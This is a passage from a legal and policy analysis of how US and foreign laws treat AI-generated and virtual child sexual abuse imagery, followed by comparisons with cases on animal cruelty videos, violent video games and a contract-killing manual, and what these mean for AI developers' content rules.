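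It is hard to know which way the results would change for wholly virtual images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that synthetic material could be worse because users can request scenes that match their own fantasies and are more violent than anything in existing collections. They also cite an Internet Watch Foundation report that some forum users discussed giving AI-generated images to people who had not offended, as a "gateway" to real CSAM. These discussions are worrying evidence of what some offenders want, but they don't show how often the images have that effect.

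On the other hand, people who trade real CSAM join networks that supply encouragement and excuses along with the images. Someone who generates images alone and offline may have much less contact with these networks. If the networks account for some of the risk found among users of real CSAM, studies of those users would overstate the risk from a solitary user. A convincing study would need to follow similar people over time and separate those who used only virtual images from those who also used recordings of abuse.

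In 2018, before the current image generators existed, the philosophers Moen and Sterri explored whether virtual images could reduce abuse by giving people another outlet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the comparison with supplying drugs to people with an addiction, because a clinic can supervise the dose but nobody supervises a person with a generator at home. This is a good reason not to call unrestricted access a treatment, but it does not prove that access increases abuse. The researchers also leave open whether a carefully controlled form of synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM, might help some people avoid offending.

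Lee noted that in 2002 the Supreme Court had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. These studies do not show such a connection. A developer does not need the same certainty, because refusing to make an image is much less serious than sending someone to prison for having it. But if a developer justifies its rule by saying the images cause abuse, it should describe this as a risk, not an established effect.

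### Grooming and the market for real images

The grooming argument is stronger than it was in 2002 because an abuser can now make a persuasive picture for a particular child. Lee accepted that virtual CSAM might become more dangerous than the cartoons and video games Kennedy compared it to. The risk is no longer hypothetical, since Anderegg allegedly sent his images to a minor.

His case also illustrates Kennedy's answer, since the government can prosecute the transfer to a minor without punishing private possession. A possession ban would let police act before an abuser contacted a child. But they would first need to discover what someone had at home, and they often find out only after that person has sent an image to somebody else.

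Much of the newer evidence on coercion concerns real children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a study of reports of financial sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to spread sexual images unless a child pays. Of the reports that identified a tactic, 11% involved threats to use fabricated sexual images of the victim. Those images are morphed images or very close to them, and most circuits already accept the harm to a recognisable child as grounds for banning them. The figure therefore adds little to the case for banning wholly virtual images.

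Kennedy's prediction that realistic virtual images would drive real ones out of the market is easier to examine now that AI has made the substitutes available. The Internet Watch Foundation received 380% more reports containing actionable AI-generated CSAM in 2024 than in 2023, according to figures Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite. That increase is in reports of synthetic images, so it does not show whether people produced more or fewer recordings of real abuse.

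Prater's conviction suggests that generated images have not fully replaced real ones, because he had videos of real abuse and had also generated his own images. One case cannot show how most buyers behave, but this one is consistent with some collectors refusing a substitute.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues also describe sellers who take custom orders for AI-generated material, and concerns that specialised models feed demand for real images. This market is a reason to punish selling, which obscenity law already does. It is a weaker reason to punish possession by someone who makes an image and keeps it, since that person pays no one and gives a producer no reason to abuse a child.

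### The problem of proof

Technology has changed most in the area that the government's fourth argument covered. In 2002, a prosecutor could still show that many images came from magazines or known collections. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* explains that most online services look for CSAM by matching files against known examples, allowing for small alterations. That method worked well while new material appeared slowly, but it works badly against generators, which produce new images each time.

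Platforms also have little reason to separate real images from computer-generated ones. US law requires them to report CSAM, and Pfefferkorn predicts in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that they will report both kinds, even though prosecutors and courts must distinguish between the two. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn (2024) warns that this will overload a system that already receives more than 30 million reports a year.

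Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that companies do not always state in their reports to NCMEC whether an image is synthetic. Some lack the information, and others fear labelling a real child's picture as AI-generated. That caution is understandable, because a child in danger could go without help if investigators believed a wrong label. But if investigators treat every picture as real, they may spend time looking for children who do not exist. Abusers can complicate this further by altering a real recording to look synthetic.

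These problems are serious, but a ban on possession would solve only some of them. If possessing a virtual image were as illegal as possessing a recording, prosecutors could convict the owner without proving which one it was, but police would still have to find out whether there was a child to rescue. The burden on NCMEC comes mainly from images that people send or post online, and the government can already prosecute those people if the images are obscene. A picture kept on a device at home creates no report until police search the device.

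Investigators who find thousands of realistic images may have to examine each one, and a defendant may claim that all of them are synthetic. PACT says that prosecutors can no longer readily tell real images from synthetic ones. If this led juries to acquit people who had recordings of real abuse, the government would have a much better argument than it had in 2002. The difficulty makes such acquittals more likely, but it is not evidence that they have become common.

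### Revise *Stanley* or *Free Speech Coalition*?

Two writers for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to *Anderegg* by calling for changes to the law. *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at this scale, and that their reasons at least deserve reconsideration. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) says the Supreme Court needs to clarify the principles of both obscenity and child pornography law. The exception in the title is presumably the right to possess obscenity at home, since that right defeated the charge.

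The two proposals would have different effects. If the Supreme Court created an exception to *Stanley* for realistic images of children, prosecutors could bring charges like the one against Anderegg. They would still have to prove that the images were obscene, so a work of serious value would remain lawful. *Free Speech Coalition* would continue to protect virtual images that are not obscene.

Overruling *Free Speech Coalition* would go much further than changing *Stanley*. Congress could then ban a realistic image of an invented child even if it had serious value, which was the problem with the 1996 Act. Films with adult actors could also be at risk unless the Court kept the part of the ruling that protects them. Changing *Stanley* is enough to deal with *Anderegg*, so anyone who wants to overrule the 2002 decision also needs an argument about images that are not obscene.

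A third approach would develop Thomas's suggestion of a narrow ban with a defence for people who can prove that no child was involved. Someone who keeps their prompts can now prove this more easily, unless the dispute is about the model's training data.

Other proposals come from law reviews. *Virtual Vice* (Wilder, 2024) argues that *Free Speech Coalition* urgently needs to be reassessed. *No Face No Case* (Jackson, 2025) proposes that courts apply a national standard in obscenity cases and that Congress amend the federal statute to criminalise AI-generated material. A national standard would make verdicts more consistent, but it would not have changed the result in *Anderegg*, where the judges assumed the images were obscene. An amended statute would face the same constitutional objection as the 1996 Act if it covered images that are neither obscene nor connected to a real child, because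 Congress cannot overrule the Court's reading of the First Amendment by statute.

*The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025) proposes human dignity as the basis for the law on CSAM. Dignity could explain why a morphed image wrongs a child who was never touched. If the law protected the dignity of children in general, it could also justify banning images of invented children, but it would then need a limit so that the ban didn't cover serious novels and drawings.

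The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, goes further and sees *Paxton* as a chance to reconsider the whole structure of obscenity law and perhaps return to older forms of regulation. But *Paxton* concerned keeping children away from pornography that adults may still watch. It doesn't follow that the government may stop adults from possessing material at home.

### The case for keeping the line

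The free-speech argument does not depend on these images having value. In 2024, Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* criticised a state bill that covered only obscene images. It argued that adding the *Miller* test for obscenity did not solve the problem, because *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material. The Seventh Circuit accepted essentially the same argument two years later. Some state laws are even more vulnerable. News From The States describes laws that cover any sexual image of a person who "appears to be a minor" and warns that they may conflict with the 2002 ruling.

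In *Stanley*, the Court refused to let a state police private thoughts. An image that someone makes and never shares is close to a written fantasy in a diary, though a finished image can leak or be sent in seconds, and it is more likely than a diary to deceive an investigator. But the possibility that someone will share an image later is usually a reason to punish the sharing.

Some people believe that criminal law should generally punish violations of rights and leave private vices to persuasion. Cavedon (2026) concludes that they can support bans on possessing and viewing child pornography, but that explaining why requires "a trip to liberalism's outer limits and beyond". Because a wholly virtual image, unlike a recording, doesn't involve a child whose rights someone has violated, supporters of a ban on such images have to point to a future victim or to some wider harm.

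Defenders of the 2002 line can also point out that the government may still do a great deal. Anderegg won this appeal but could still go to prison on the remaining charges. Courts can also keep the line and still consider new evidence, because the Supreme Court rejected the link between virtual images and abuse on the record it had. If researchers found a strong and direct link, prosecutors could present it in the next case without asking the justices to overrule anything.

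## How do countries that ban invented depictions draw the line?

Prosecutors in England could have charged Steven Anderegg with possessing his images at home. Gullon-Scott (2026) writes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional rules that protected him have "no real counterpart in the United Kingdom". The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression in Britain, but it allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society to prevent crime or protect other people. Courts in Canada and Sweden also weigh free expression against harm. Legislatures in these countries therefore have more room to ban invented depictions than Congress has, but they disagree about how much to ban.

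### Britain's two offences

The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally covered only indecent photographs of children. In 1994 Parliament added the "pseudo-photograph", an image made by computer graphics or any other means "which appears to be a photograph", as quoted in the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Congress adopted a similar appearance test two years later. Making such an image carries up to ten years in prison and possessing one up to five, the same maximums as for a photograph of a real child. Having a legitimate reason to possess the image, such as research, is a defence, but there is no exception for private use and no defence of artistic merit. The jury must still find the image indecent by ordinary standards of propriety.

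English judges have taken the wording literally. In a case from 2000, a man had taped together parts of two photographs. The court held that the result did not appear to be a photograph because it was so obviously made from two, although a photocopy of it might. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) for England and Wales tells prosecutors to ask whether an image would look like a photograph if printed, and some AI-generated images easily would.

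Drawings and cartoons fall under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, which made it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The child can be imaginary. The official notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* explain that an image must meet three conditions:

1. It is pornographic, meaning one must reasonably assume that someone produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal.
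2. It focuses on a child's genitals or anal region, or shows one of the sexual acts listed in the Act.
3. It is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.

The maximum sentence is three years. The Act exempts films that the British Board of Film Classification has approved, but not scenes extracted from them for sexual arousal. It also provides defences for people who had a legitimate reason, people who had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was, and people who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

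This offence combines a subject-matter rule with an obscenity test. Unlike *Miller*, it has no test for serious value, but its first condition gives some protection to serious work, since few people would assume that the author of a graphic memoir about abuse drew it mainly to arouse readers. The Act also covers how to judge an image that is an integral part of a story told in pictures, which the Eighth Circuit did not examine in *Seaton*. The court can consider the whole series, and may find that the image is not pornographic even if it would be on its own.

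People who own only drawings can still be convicted of the offence. In 2014, Robul Hoque of Middlesbrough admitted possessing prohibited images in the style of Japanese comics and received a nine-month suspended sentence. In *Possession of prohibited images of children*, Antoniou (2013) reviewed the offence's first three years and argued that its scope was already too broad.

Neither offence covers written stories, which England instead handles under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. The Act punishes publishing but not simple possession, and it has a defence for work that serves literature, art or learning. The Court of Appeal decided in 2012 that an online chat with one other person could count as publishing, a result close to the one in *Whorley*.

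### Canada's exceptions

In *R. v. Sharpe*, decided in January 2001, the Supreme Court of Canada considered much the same arguments that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the following year. John Robin Sharpe had written stories about the sexual abuse of boys and owned photographs of real boys. Canada's Criminal Code banned possessing visual material that showed a person who "is or is depicted as being" under eighteen in explicit sexual activity, and written material that advocated sexual crimes against children. Two lower courts had ruled that the possession offence violated freedom of expression.

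Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for six of the nine justices, upheld most of the possession ban. She held that "person" includes an imaginary person, because Parliament wanted to prevent harm to children and an invented image could contribute to that harm. The government had argued that such material distorts users' thinking, feeds their fantasies and helps them groom children, that producing it can involve abuse, and that banning possession helps the police. McLachlin acknowledged that the evidence on fantasies was mixed, since the material might incite some people and give others relief. But she did not require scientific proof, only that Parliament had a "reasoned apprehension of harm".

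That standard explains much of the difference from *Free Speech Coalition*. Justice Kennedy found similar evidence too weak, while McLachlin accepted a plausible risk as grounds for a ban. Better research on virtual images could change the American result more easily than the Canadian one.

McLachlin then narrowed the law by creating two exceptions. The first covers written or visual works that the accused alone made and kept, solely for personal use, such as a diary, a private story or a drawing in a notebook. The second covers recordings that people make of their own lawful sexual activity and keep private. McLachlin thought that banning such material intruded deeply on private thought and did little to protect children. Both exceptions apply to making the material as well as possessing it, so Canada settled the question of private production in 2001, which the Seventh Circuit did not have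 to decide in *Anderegg*.

The first exception less clearly protects someone who uses an image generator. A person who types a prompt arguably has not created the picture "alone", since the software produced most of it. If the generator runs on a company's servers, the company may also hold the picture. The court was thinking of self-expression with a pen or a camera, and its reasoning fits poorly with a model that produces a thousand pictures from one sentence.

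The Criminal Code also had a defence of artistic merit. McLachlin held that any objectively established artistic value was enough, however small, and that the work did not have to meet community standards. Judges could consider the creator's intentions, the work's form and content, its links to artistic traditions, expert opinion and how it was produced or displayed. At Sharpe's new trial in 2002, the judge acquitted him over the stories, partly because they had some artistic merit, and convicted him over the photographs.

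Parliament tightened the law in 2005. It replaced artistic merit with a defence for people who have a legitimate purpose related to art, education, science, medicine or justice, and whose conduct does not pose an undue risk of harm to minors. It also extended the ban to writing whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of illegal sexual activity with a minor. This let prosecutors pursue much more fiction. Prosecutors in Quebec charged Yvan Godbout over a short passage about abuse in a horror novel based on *Hansel and Gretel*. A judge acquitted him in 2020 and found parts of the law on written material unconstitutional. Godbout still went through an arrest and a trial over a passage that most readers would recognise as a depiction of something terrible, and a defence for art is less useful to writers who cannot afford to go to court.

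### Two rulings on cartoons

In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), the Supreme Court of New South Wales had to decide whether a cartoon character could be a "person" under the law. A magistrate had convicted Alan McEwen and fined him 3,000 Australian dollars over sexual cartoons modelled on the children in *The Simpsons*. State law then covered material that depicted or described a person "apparently under" sixteen in a sexual context, in a way that would offend reasonable people. McEwen argued that a "person" had to be a real human being, or at least a realistic one.

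Justice Michael Adams disagreed. The characters had the wrong number of fingers and odd faces, but a figure can depart from human anatomy and still depict a person. He recognised an important difference between real and imaginary people, but thought the legislators also wanted to deter cartoons that might fuel demand for real abuse material. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this market argument in 2002, and it is weaker for cartoons than for photorealistic images. Nobody could pass off a Simpsons drawing as a recording of real abuse, and it is hard to see why owning the drawing would make someone more likely to buy such a recording.

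The Swedish case involved Simon Lundström, a manga translator. Lower courts had convicted him of possessing sexual drawings of children, and 39 of the drawings were still at issue when the Supreme Court of Sweden acquitted him in June 2012. The judges accepted that the drawings were pornographic and that the figures were children in the ordinary sense of the word. But they reasoned that nobody could mistake the figures for real children, so punishing possession would restrict constitutionally protected expression more than the law's purpose required. One drawing was more realistic, but the court found his possession of it justifiable in the circumstances.

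Both courts were therefore willing to call a cartoon figure a child, but they disagreed on whether a purely fictional figure called for an exception. Australia has no general constitutional right to free expression, so Adams mainly had to interpret the statute, while the Swedish judges could ask whether applying theirs was proportionate. In effect, the Swedish judges turned a broad rule about what a picture depicts into a test of how it looks. Sweden also exempts people who draw or paint such a picture by hand and do not intend to share it. This exemption resembles the Canadian one, but it refers to handicraft and so fits generated images poorly.

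New South Wales tightened its law in 2010 by abolishing a separate defence for artistic purposes. Courts now consider artistic merit as one factor in deciding whether the material is offensive, so a work can have some merit and still be illegal.

### Laws that leave drawings out

Japan's law on child pornography covers depictions of real children, which makes it a provenance test. Parliament banned possession in 2014 but left manga, animation and other drawings of invented children outside the law. The books for which Christopher Handley was imprisoned in Iowa were therefore not child pornography in Japan, where they were published. Computer graphics can still be illegal if they depict a real child. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the conviction of a man who had made such images from photographs of a real girl. Sellers of drawings must also comply with general obscenity law, under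 which a Tokyo court convicted a manga publisher in 2004.

The law differs in a similar way within the United Kingdom. The offence of possessing prohibited images does not extend to Scotland, where the corresponding law on indecent images covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* keeps this difference in its new offence on image generators. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence covers software for making either photorealistic images or prohibited drawings, while in Scotland it covers only software for making photorealistic images.

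### New laws on generators

The Act defines a generator as a "thing", including a program or an online service, that someone has made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. Making, possessing or supplying one carries up to five years in prison. The offence did not take effect when the Act became law, and the official text still listed it as not yet in force on 25 August 2026.

According to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government is targeting people who optimise ordinary models to generate abuse imagery, for example by training them on such imagery, and does not intend to criminalise AI developers. The factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Such a model directly harms identifiable people, so the case for banning it does not depend on what its users might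 later do. The case for banning a tool that can only draw imaginary characters is more speculative.

The same Act widens an offence on "paedophile manuals" to include advice on creating abuse images. The offence previously did not cover guides to making pseudo-photographs. This matters for text models because written instructions can be illegal in Britain even where a written story is not.

The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish "realistic images" of children, whether or not the child exists, and leaves cartoons to national law. Member states may exempt someone who makes a realistic image and keeps it solely for private use, provided there is no risk that it will spread and they used no pornographic material showing a child to make it. The drafters could not have had current image generators in mind, but the last condition seems to rule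 out the exemption for images from a model trained on recordings of abuse. It would be very hard to check whether a model had been trained on such recordings.

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a revised directive on 22 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). The new offences include making and distributing AI-generated abuse material, according to a summary in CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*. Designing, adapting or distributing AI systems intended to produce such material will also be a crime (Eunews, 2026).

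The agreement was provisional and needed approval from the full Parliament and the Council. In early November, the EPP Group, the largest political group, announced in *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* (2026) that the Civil Liberties Committee was about to endorse it. After approval, member states will need time to change their laws. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026) expects the directive to close gaps between national laws that offenders have exploited. The directive should help with generators, but it sets only minimum standards, so some countries will probably continue to ban drawings that others allow.

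### How old is an invented person?

An invented person has no date of birth, so a law that covers such people needs another way to decide who is a child. Most rely on how the person appears to an observer:

| Law | Main test | How a court decides age | Fictional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, pseudo-photographs | Appearance, plus indecency | The impression the image conveys is of someone under 18 | Not covered |
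| England and Wales, drawings | Subject matter, plus obscenity | Same as for pseudo-photographs | Not covered |
| Canada | Subject matter, with exceptions | A reasonable observer would see someone under 18 | Covered in some cases |
| New South Wales in 2008 | Subject matter, plus offensiveness | The person is apparently under 16 | Covered |
| Sweden after 2012 | Appearance, in effect | Puberty is visibly incomplete, or the image and its circumstances show someone under 18 | Not covered |
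| EU directive of 2011 | Appearance | The image realistically shows someone under 18 | Not covered |
| Japan | Provenance | The court must find that a real child was under 18 | Not covered |

Under the British rule, a court must treat a figure as a child if the "predominant impression" is of a child, even if the figure has some adult features. An artist therefore cannot escape the law by giving a childlike character an adult body part or adding a caption saying the character is 300 years old. McLachlin's test in *Sharpe* similarly depends on what an observer would see in the picture, not on what its creator or owner had in mind.

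These rules make an obvious evasion harder, but they help less with older teenagers, where Handley's objection about guessing a character's age still applies. Manga makes the guess harder because its artists often draw adults with large eyes and small faces. A juror who is unsure can acquit, but a model has no comparable way to resolve the doubt and must either produce the picture or refuse. Refusing every character who might look seventeen would also exclude many adult characters.

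Since 6 November 2026, England and Wales have also had an offence that depends on the role a person is playing. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that it covers explicit, realistic pornography in which a reasonable person would think that someone "is, or is pretending to be, under 16". The pretence makes the image illegal even if the performer is obviously an adult. Possession carries up to three years in prison and publication up to five. There are defences for people with a legitimate reason and for people who took part in the act themselves and meet further conditions.

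The British offence covers only pornography, so it threatens serious films much less than the American ban on sexual images of young-looking adults did. But the British government justifies it by saying that such material may normalise child abuse, and Kennedy considered that kind of indirect harm not enough to justify a ban.

A caption about a character's age therefore has different effects under these laws. In England, a drawing that looks like a child does not become lawful because the caption calls the character an adult. A realistic pornographic video of an obvious adult can become unlawful if the character is said to be fifteen. Written fiction has no body to look at, so a stated age is important evidence, but a writer can say a character is nineteen and then describe a child. A model would have to consider the stated age together with the character's body, behaviour and circumstances,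 and give any clear sign of childhood more weight than the stated age.

### One model under many laws

Suppose a comic-book artist asks a model for help with an explicit, unrealistic drawing of an invented teenager. Japan's child pornography law doesn't cover the drawing. A Swedish court would probably protect someone who only possessed it. In England, its legality depends on whether it seems designed to arouse and is obscene, and in Canada, on the artist's purpose and the risk to children. An Australian court would ask whether reasonable people would find it offensive. A company that offers the same model in all five countries can follow the strictest rule everywhere, apply each country's law to users there, or write its own rule.

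The strictest rule is the easiest to apply, but no country is strictest on everything. England punishes possession of drawings but not of written stories, while Canada prohibits some stories but has a defence for art. If a cautious company combined every country's prohibitions and dropped the exceptions, it would create a rule that no legislature has adopted. A Canadian novelist would lose a defence that Canada's Parliament deliberately provided, and whenever one government widened its law, the restrictions would expand for users everywhere.

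Following each country's law would respect the choices of voters and courts. But the company may be wrong about where a user is, because the user may be travelling, hiding their location, or using the model through another company's app. Two co-authors in Osaka and Toronto could also receive different answers about the same page. Even if the company knew every user's location, the model would still have to predict how a local jury would judge obscenity or artistic purpose. This approach therefore works better for definite local rules, such as the new British offence, than for rules that depend on the merits of a work.

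A company can also set a stricter rule than local law, such as refusing to make drawings that are legal in Japan, because none of these laws requires it to produce anything. It has much less freedom to be more permissive, whether the legal risk falls on the company or only on the user. A worldwide ban on realistic sexualised images of children would block little that is legal now, since most of these countries already prohibit them. Drawings are more contested, but a company that wants one rule for England, Canada and Australia has good reason to refuse pornographic drawings of children.

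A company has the most room for its own judgment with text. It could base its rule on whether the material has a sexual purpose, as several of these laws do. One test in the British law on drawings is whether someone made the image mainly for arousal, and Canada's definition of prohibited writing refers to description "for a sexual purpose". Under such a rule, the model would refuse erotic writing about children but allow a novel that depicts abuse and its consequences without eroticising it. The model could often apply the rule from the requested passage alone, without trusting the user's account of why they want it. The company would still have to defend the rule on its merits, because in many countries it could not truthfully say that the law required the refusal.

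## Do these tests carry over to violent or dangerous fiction?

Most dark fiction isn't sexual. People also ask AI models for stories about war, torture, terrorism and murder, and developers must decide whether any of the reasoning about CSAM and obscenity applies to these stories. In 2010 and 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down two laws that extended this reasoning to depictions of animal cruelty and to violent video games. An earlier case, about a manual for contract killers, involved a danger that has little to do with what a work depicts.

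### Cruelty to animals

In 1999 Congress made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. Legislators were mainly targeting "crush videos", which show people torturing small animals to death for viewers with a particular sexual fetish. But the statute covered any depiction of someone intentionally wounding or killing a living animal, provided the act was illegal under federal law or in the state where the defendant made, sold or possessed the depiction. Prosecutors used it against Robert Stevens, who sold videos of pit bulls fighting each other and hunting wild boar. He received a 37-month sentence.

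In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held 8–1 that the statute was overbroad. Chief Justice John Roberts called the government's proposal to weigh the value of speech against its social costs "startling and dangerous". In his view, the American people had already struck that balance when they adopted the First Amendment, and judges may not revise it whenever some speech seems worthless.

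The government had taken its test from remarks in the Court's opinions, including *Ferber*. Roberts answered that such remarks describe the existing exceptions and are not a method for adding new ones. This is a generous reading of *Ferber*, because much of White's opinion is about how little the material was worth. But it makes the law more predictable, because anyone who wants a new exception has to show that the speech belongs to a category that has long been unprotected, such as fraud, incitement or speech that forms part of a crime.

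Congress had also exempted works of "serious" value, borrowing the word from *Miller*. Roberts pointed out that under *Miller*, serious value protects sexual material that would otherwise be obscene, but it is not a condition for protecting speech in general. Most of what people say to each other would fail such a condition, and so would most stories people ask a chatbot to write. A rule that allowed violence only in serious literature would exclude much harmless entertainment.

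The law was so broad that it covered any hunting magazine sold in the District of Columbia, where hunting is illegal. The Court cited estimates that hunting magazines brought in $135 million a year and crush videos about $1 million. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but it had earlier promised to prosecute only cruelty with a sexual appeal and then charged Stevens over dogfighting videos. A developer relies on a similar promise when it writes a very broad ban and trusts its model to apply it sensibly.

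Congress replaced the law within eight months. The *Animal Crush Video Prohibition Act of 2010* combines a provenance test with an obscenity test. It applies only if a video or other image shows "actual conduct" in which a living animal suffers serious injury and is also obscene. Closely following *Ferber*, Congress found that people commit the cruelty mainly to make the videos and are hard to catch because they work in secret. A cartoon or short story about the same acts falls outside the law because no animal suffered.

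A federal trial judge in Texas struck down the new version too, believing that Congress had meant a kind of obscenity that did not require sexual conduct. The Fifth Circuit reversed. In *United States of America v. Ashley Nicole Richards; Brent Justice*, Higginson (2014) held that "obscene" in a federal statute means obscene under *Miller*, which requires sexual conduct. The defendants also complained that Congress had singled out one subject within obscenity. Judge Higginson replied that Congress was trying to prevent the torture and killing of animals, not suppress a message.

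Congress also banned the cruelty itself in 2019, but under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2021), a video must still both show real cruelty and be obscene. The offence therefore doesn't cover a recording of animal torture with no sexual appeal, although the suffering is just as real. In *Stevens*, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress could ban recordings of extreme cruelty without relying on obscenity, but Congress chose not to attempt such a ban.

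### Violent video games

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The law covered games that let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault "an image of a human being". It adapted the three-part *Miller* test to violence and children. Sellers faced a fine of up to $1,000. The games industry sued before the state could enforce the law.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), seven justices found California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors unconstitutional. Justice Scalia, writing for five of them, held that obscenity covers only sexual conduct, so a state cannot make violence obscene by copying the wording of *Miller*. He also found no American tradition of keeping violent stories away from children. His examples included Homer's Odysseus, who blinds a Cyclops with a heated stake, and William Golding's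 *Lord of the Flies*, a common school text in which boys murder one of their own.

California argued that games are different because the player takes part in the violence. Scalia replied that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since at least 1969, and that participation is a matter of degree. Someone who writes a story with a chatbot, one turn at a time, decides the plot in much the same way.

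Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but not with Scalia's reasoning, and described some extremely brutal games, a few with racist themes. Scalia answered that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression." He also explained why *Stevens* did not help California. A narrower animal cruelty law might be valid if it covered only videos of real crimes, but nobody claimed that a game's virtual characters had committed crimes.

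### What the studies of games showed

California's ban had to meet strict scrutiny because violent games are protected speech. The state conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing studies. Scalia rejected this argument because a state that restricts protected speech bears the risk of uncertainty. The standard in Canada's *Sharpe* case would have been much easier to meet.

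The state relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, nearly all of this research showed correlation, not causation, and most of the studies had significant flaws that the researchers admitted. The effects were very small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Scalia thought common sense could have predicted this result and that preventing it was not a compelling interest.

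Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that violent games and television violence had effects of about the same size. He also acknowledged that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played a game rated suitable for everyone, or looked at a picture of a gun. California had restricted none of those. Its law therefore covered only a small part of the problem the state said it was worried about, and Scalia considered that enough to defeat it.

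The criticism about correlation seems slightly unfair, because comparing children who have just played a violent game with children who have just played another game can provide some evidence of causation. The studies' greater weakness is that they measured effects such as thinking of an aggressive word or making more noise for a few minutes, which are very different from assaulting someone.

Scalia's majority opinion allowed that violent games might be a problem and that perhaps none of the justices would let their own children play them. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed academic articles on both sides and concluded that California had met its burden, although he could not say whether the studies he relied on were right. Scalia treated that uncertainty as a reason to strike the law down.

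Breyer also objected that states may restrict sales of nude pictures to minors but not sales of games about torture and killing, which are arguably more harmful. The majority relied on history, since obscenity is an old exception to free speech and violence is not. That history neither binds a private company nor justifies its policy, so the company needs a different reason if its model refuses sexual stories more readily than violent ones.

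### The murder manual

In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's ex-husband had hired him. More than a year earlier, Perry had bought a manual for contract killers from the publisher Paladin Enterprises, and he followed a number of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

For one early motion only, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and commit murder, and that the book had helped Perry. It argued that the First Amendment protected the company anyway. The trial judge agreed, but the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) and allowed the suit to continue.

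Judge Michael Luttig's opinion depends on the difference between advocacy and instruction. *Brandenburg* protects "mere abstract teaching" that violence is morally right or necessary, and the trial judge had taken this to cover teaching of every kind. Luttig thought that teaching someone how to commit a murder helps them do it, and that the law can punish such help even when it consists only of words. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about published instructions for making illegal drugs.

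This reasoning is compatible with *Stevens*, because speech that forms part of a crime is one of the old exceptions Roberts listed. Fagan, in a law review comment on *Rice*, instead balances the manual's value against its danger to society. After *Stevens*, such balancing could not create a new exception on its own.

The publisher's intent also mattered. Luttig accepted that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. Federal law on explosives has a comparable limit. Volokh explains in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* that it is an offence to distribute instructions intending that someone use them to commit a crime, or to give them to a person knowing that he or she plans to do so.

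Media organisations feared that the ruling would make film-makers and novelists liable whenever someone copied a crime from their work. Luttig replied that the makers of such works almost never intend to help criminals, and that the context of a scene normally rules out that intention. He added that news reporting, however explicit, could never create this kind of liability. According to We Are The Mighty, the parties later settled and the book went out of print, so no jury decided what Paladin had intended.

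### The same instruction in a novel

Paladin had added notices saying that the book was "for academic study only!" and for information. The Fourth Circuit held that these notices were plainly not enough to change how anyone would understand the text that followed. A fictional setting can have the same weakness, because if a character recites a complete and accurate method, a reader can ignore the character and follow the method.

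Luttig did not have to decide a case about a novel. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a 2013 supplement to their constitutional law textbook, Gillman, Graber and Whittington ask whether presenting the manual's instructions as "part of a dramatic narrative" would change the analysis. Bruce Sanford, a media lawyer, had argued in a brief supporting Paladin that there was "no principled distinction" between the information in the manual and similar information in fiction. Taylor replied in *A Constitutional Suicide Pact?* that the distinction was Paladin's admitted intent.

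Intent is a good reason for a court to treat a thriller writer differently from Paladin, but the same information is no less useful to a murderer when it comes from a thriller. Intent is little help to an AI developer. The developer does not want anyone to commit murder, and a user who does will seldom admit it. If a user does reveal a plan, the model should refuse, whatever form the request takes. Otherwise the developer has to judge the text mainly by what it would help someone do.

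The intent requirement protects chemistry textbooks, hunting guides and much other ordinary writing that a criminal could misuse, so dropping it would leave that writing less protected. Volokh considers several other possible limits, including how severe the harm is and how much the text helps a criminal, and a developer could use both. Volokh also gives web addresses for some of the pages the article discusses, reasoning that anyone could find them with an obvious search. That argument is reasonable for information that is already easy to find and use, but weaker if a model would have to assemble scattered facts or correct mistakes in them.

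### Depiction, injury and use

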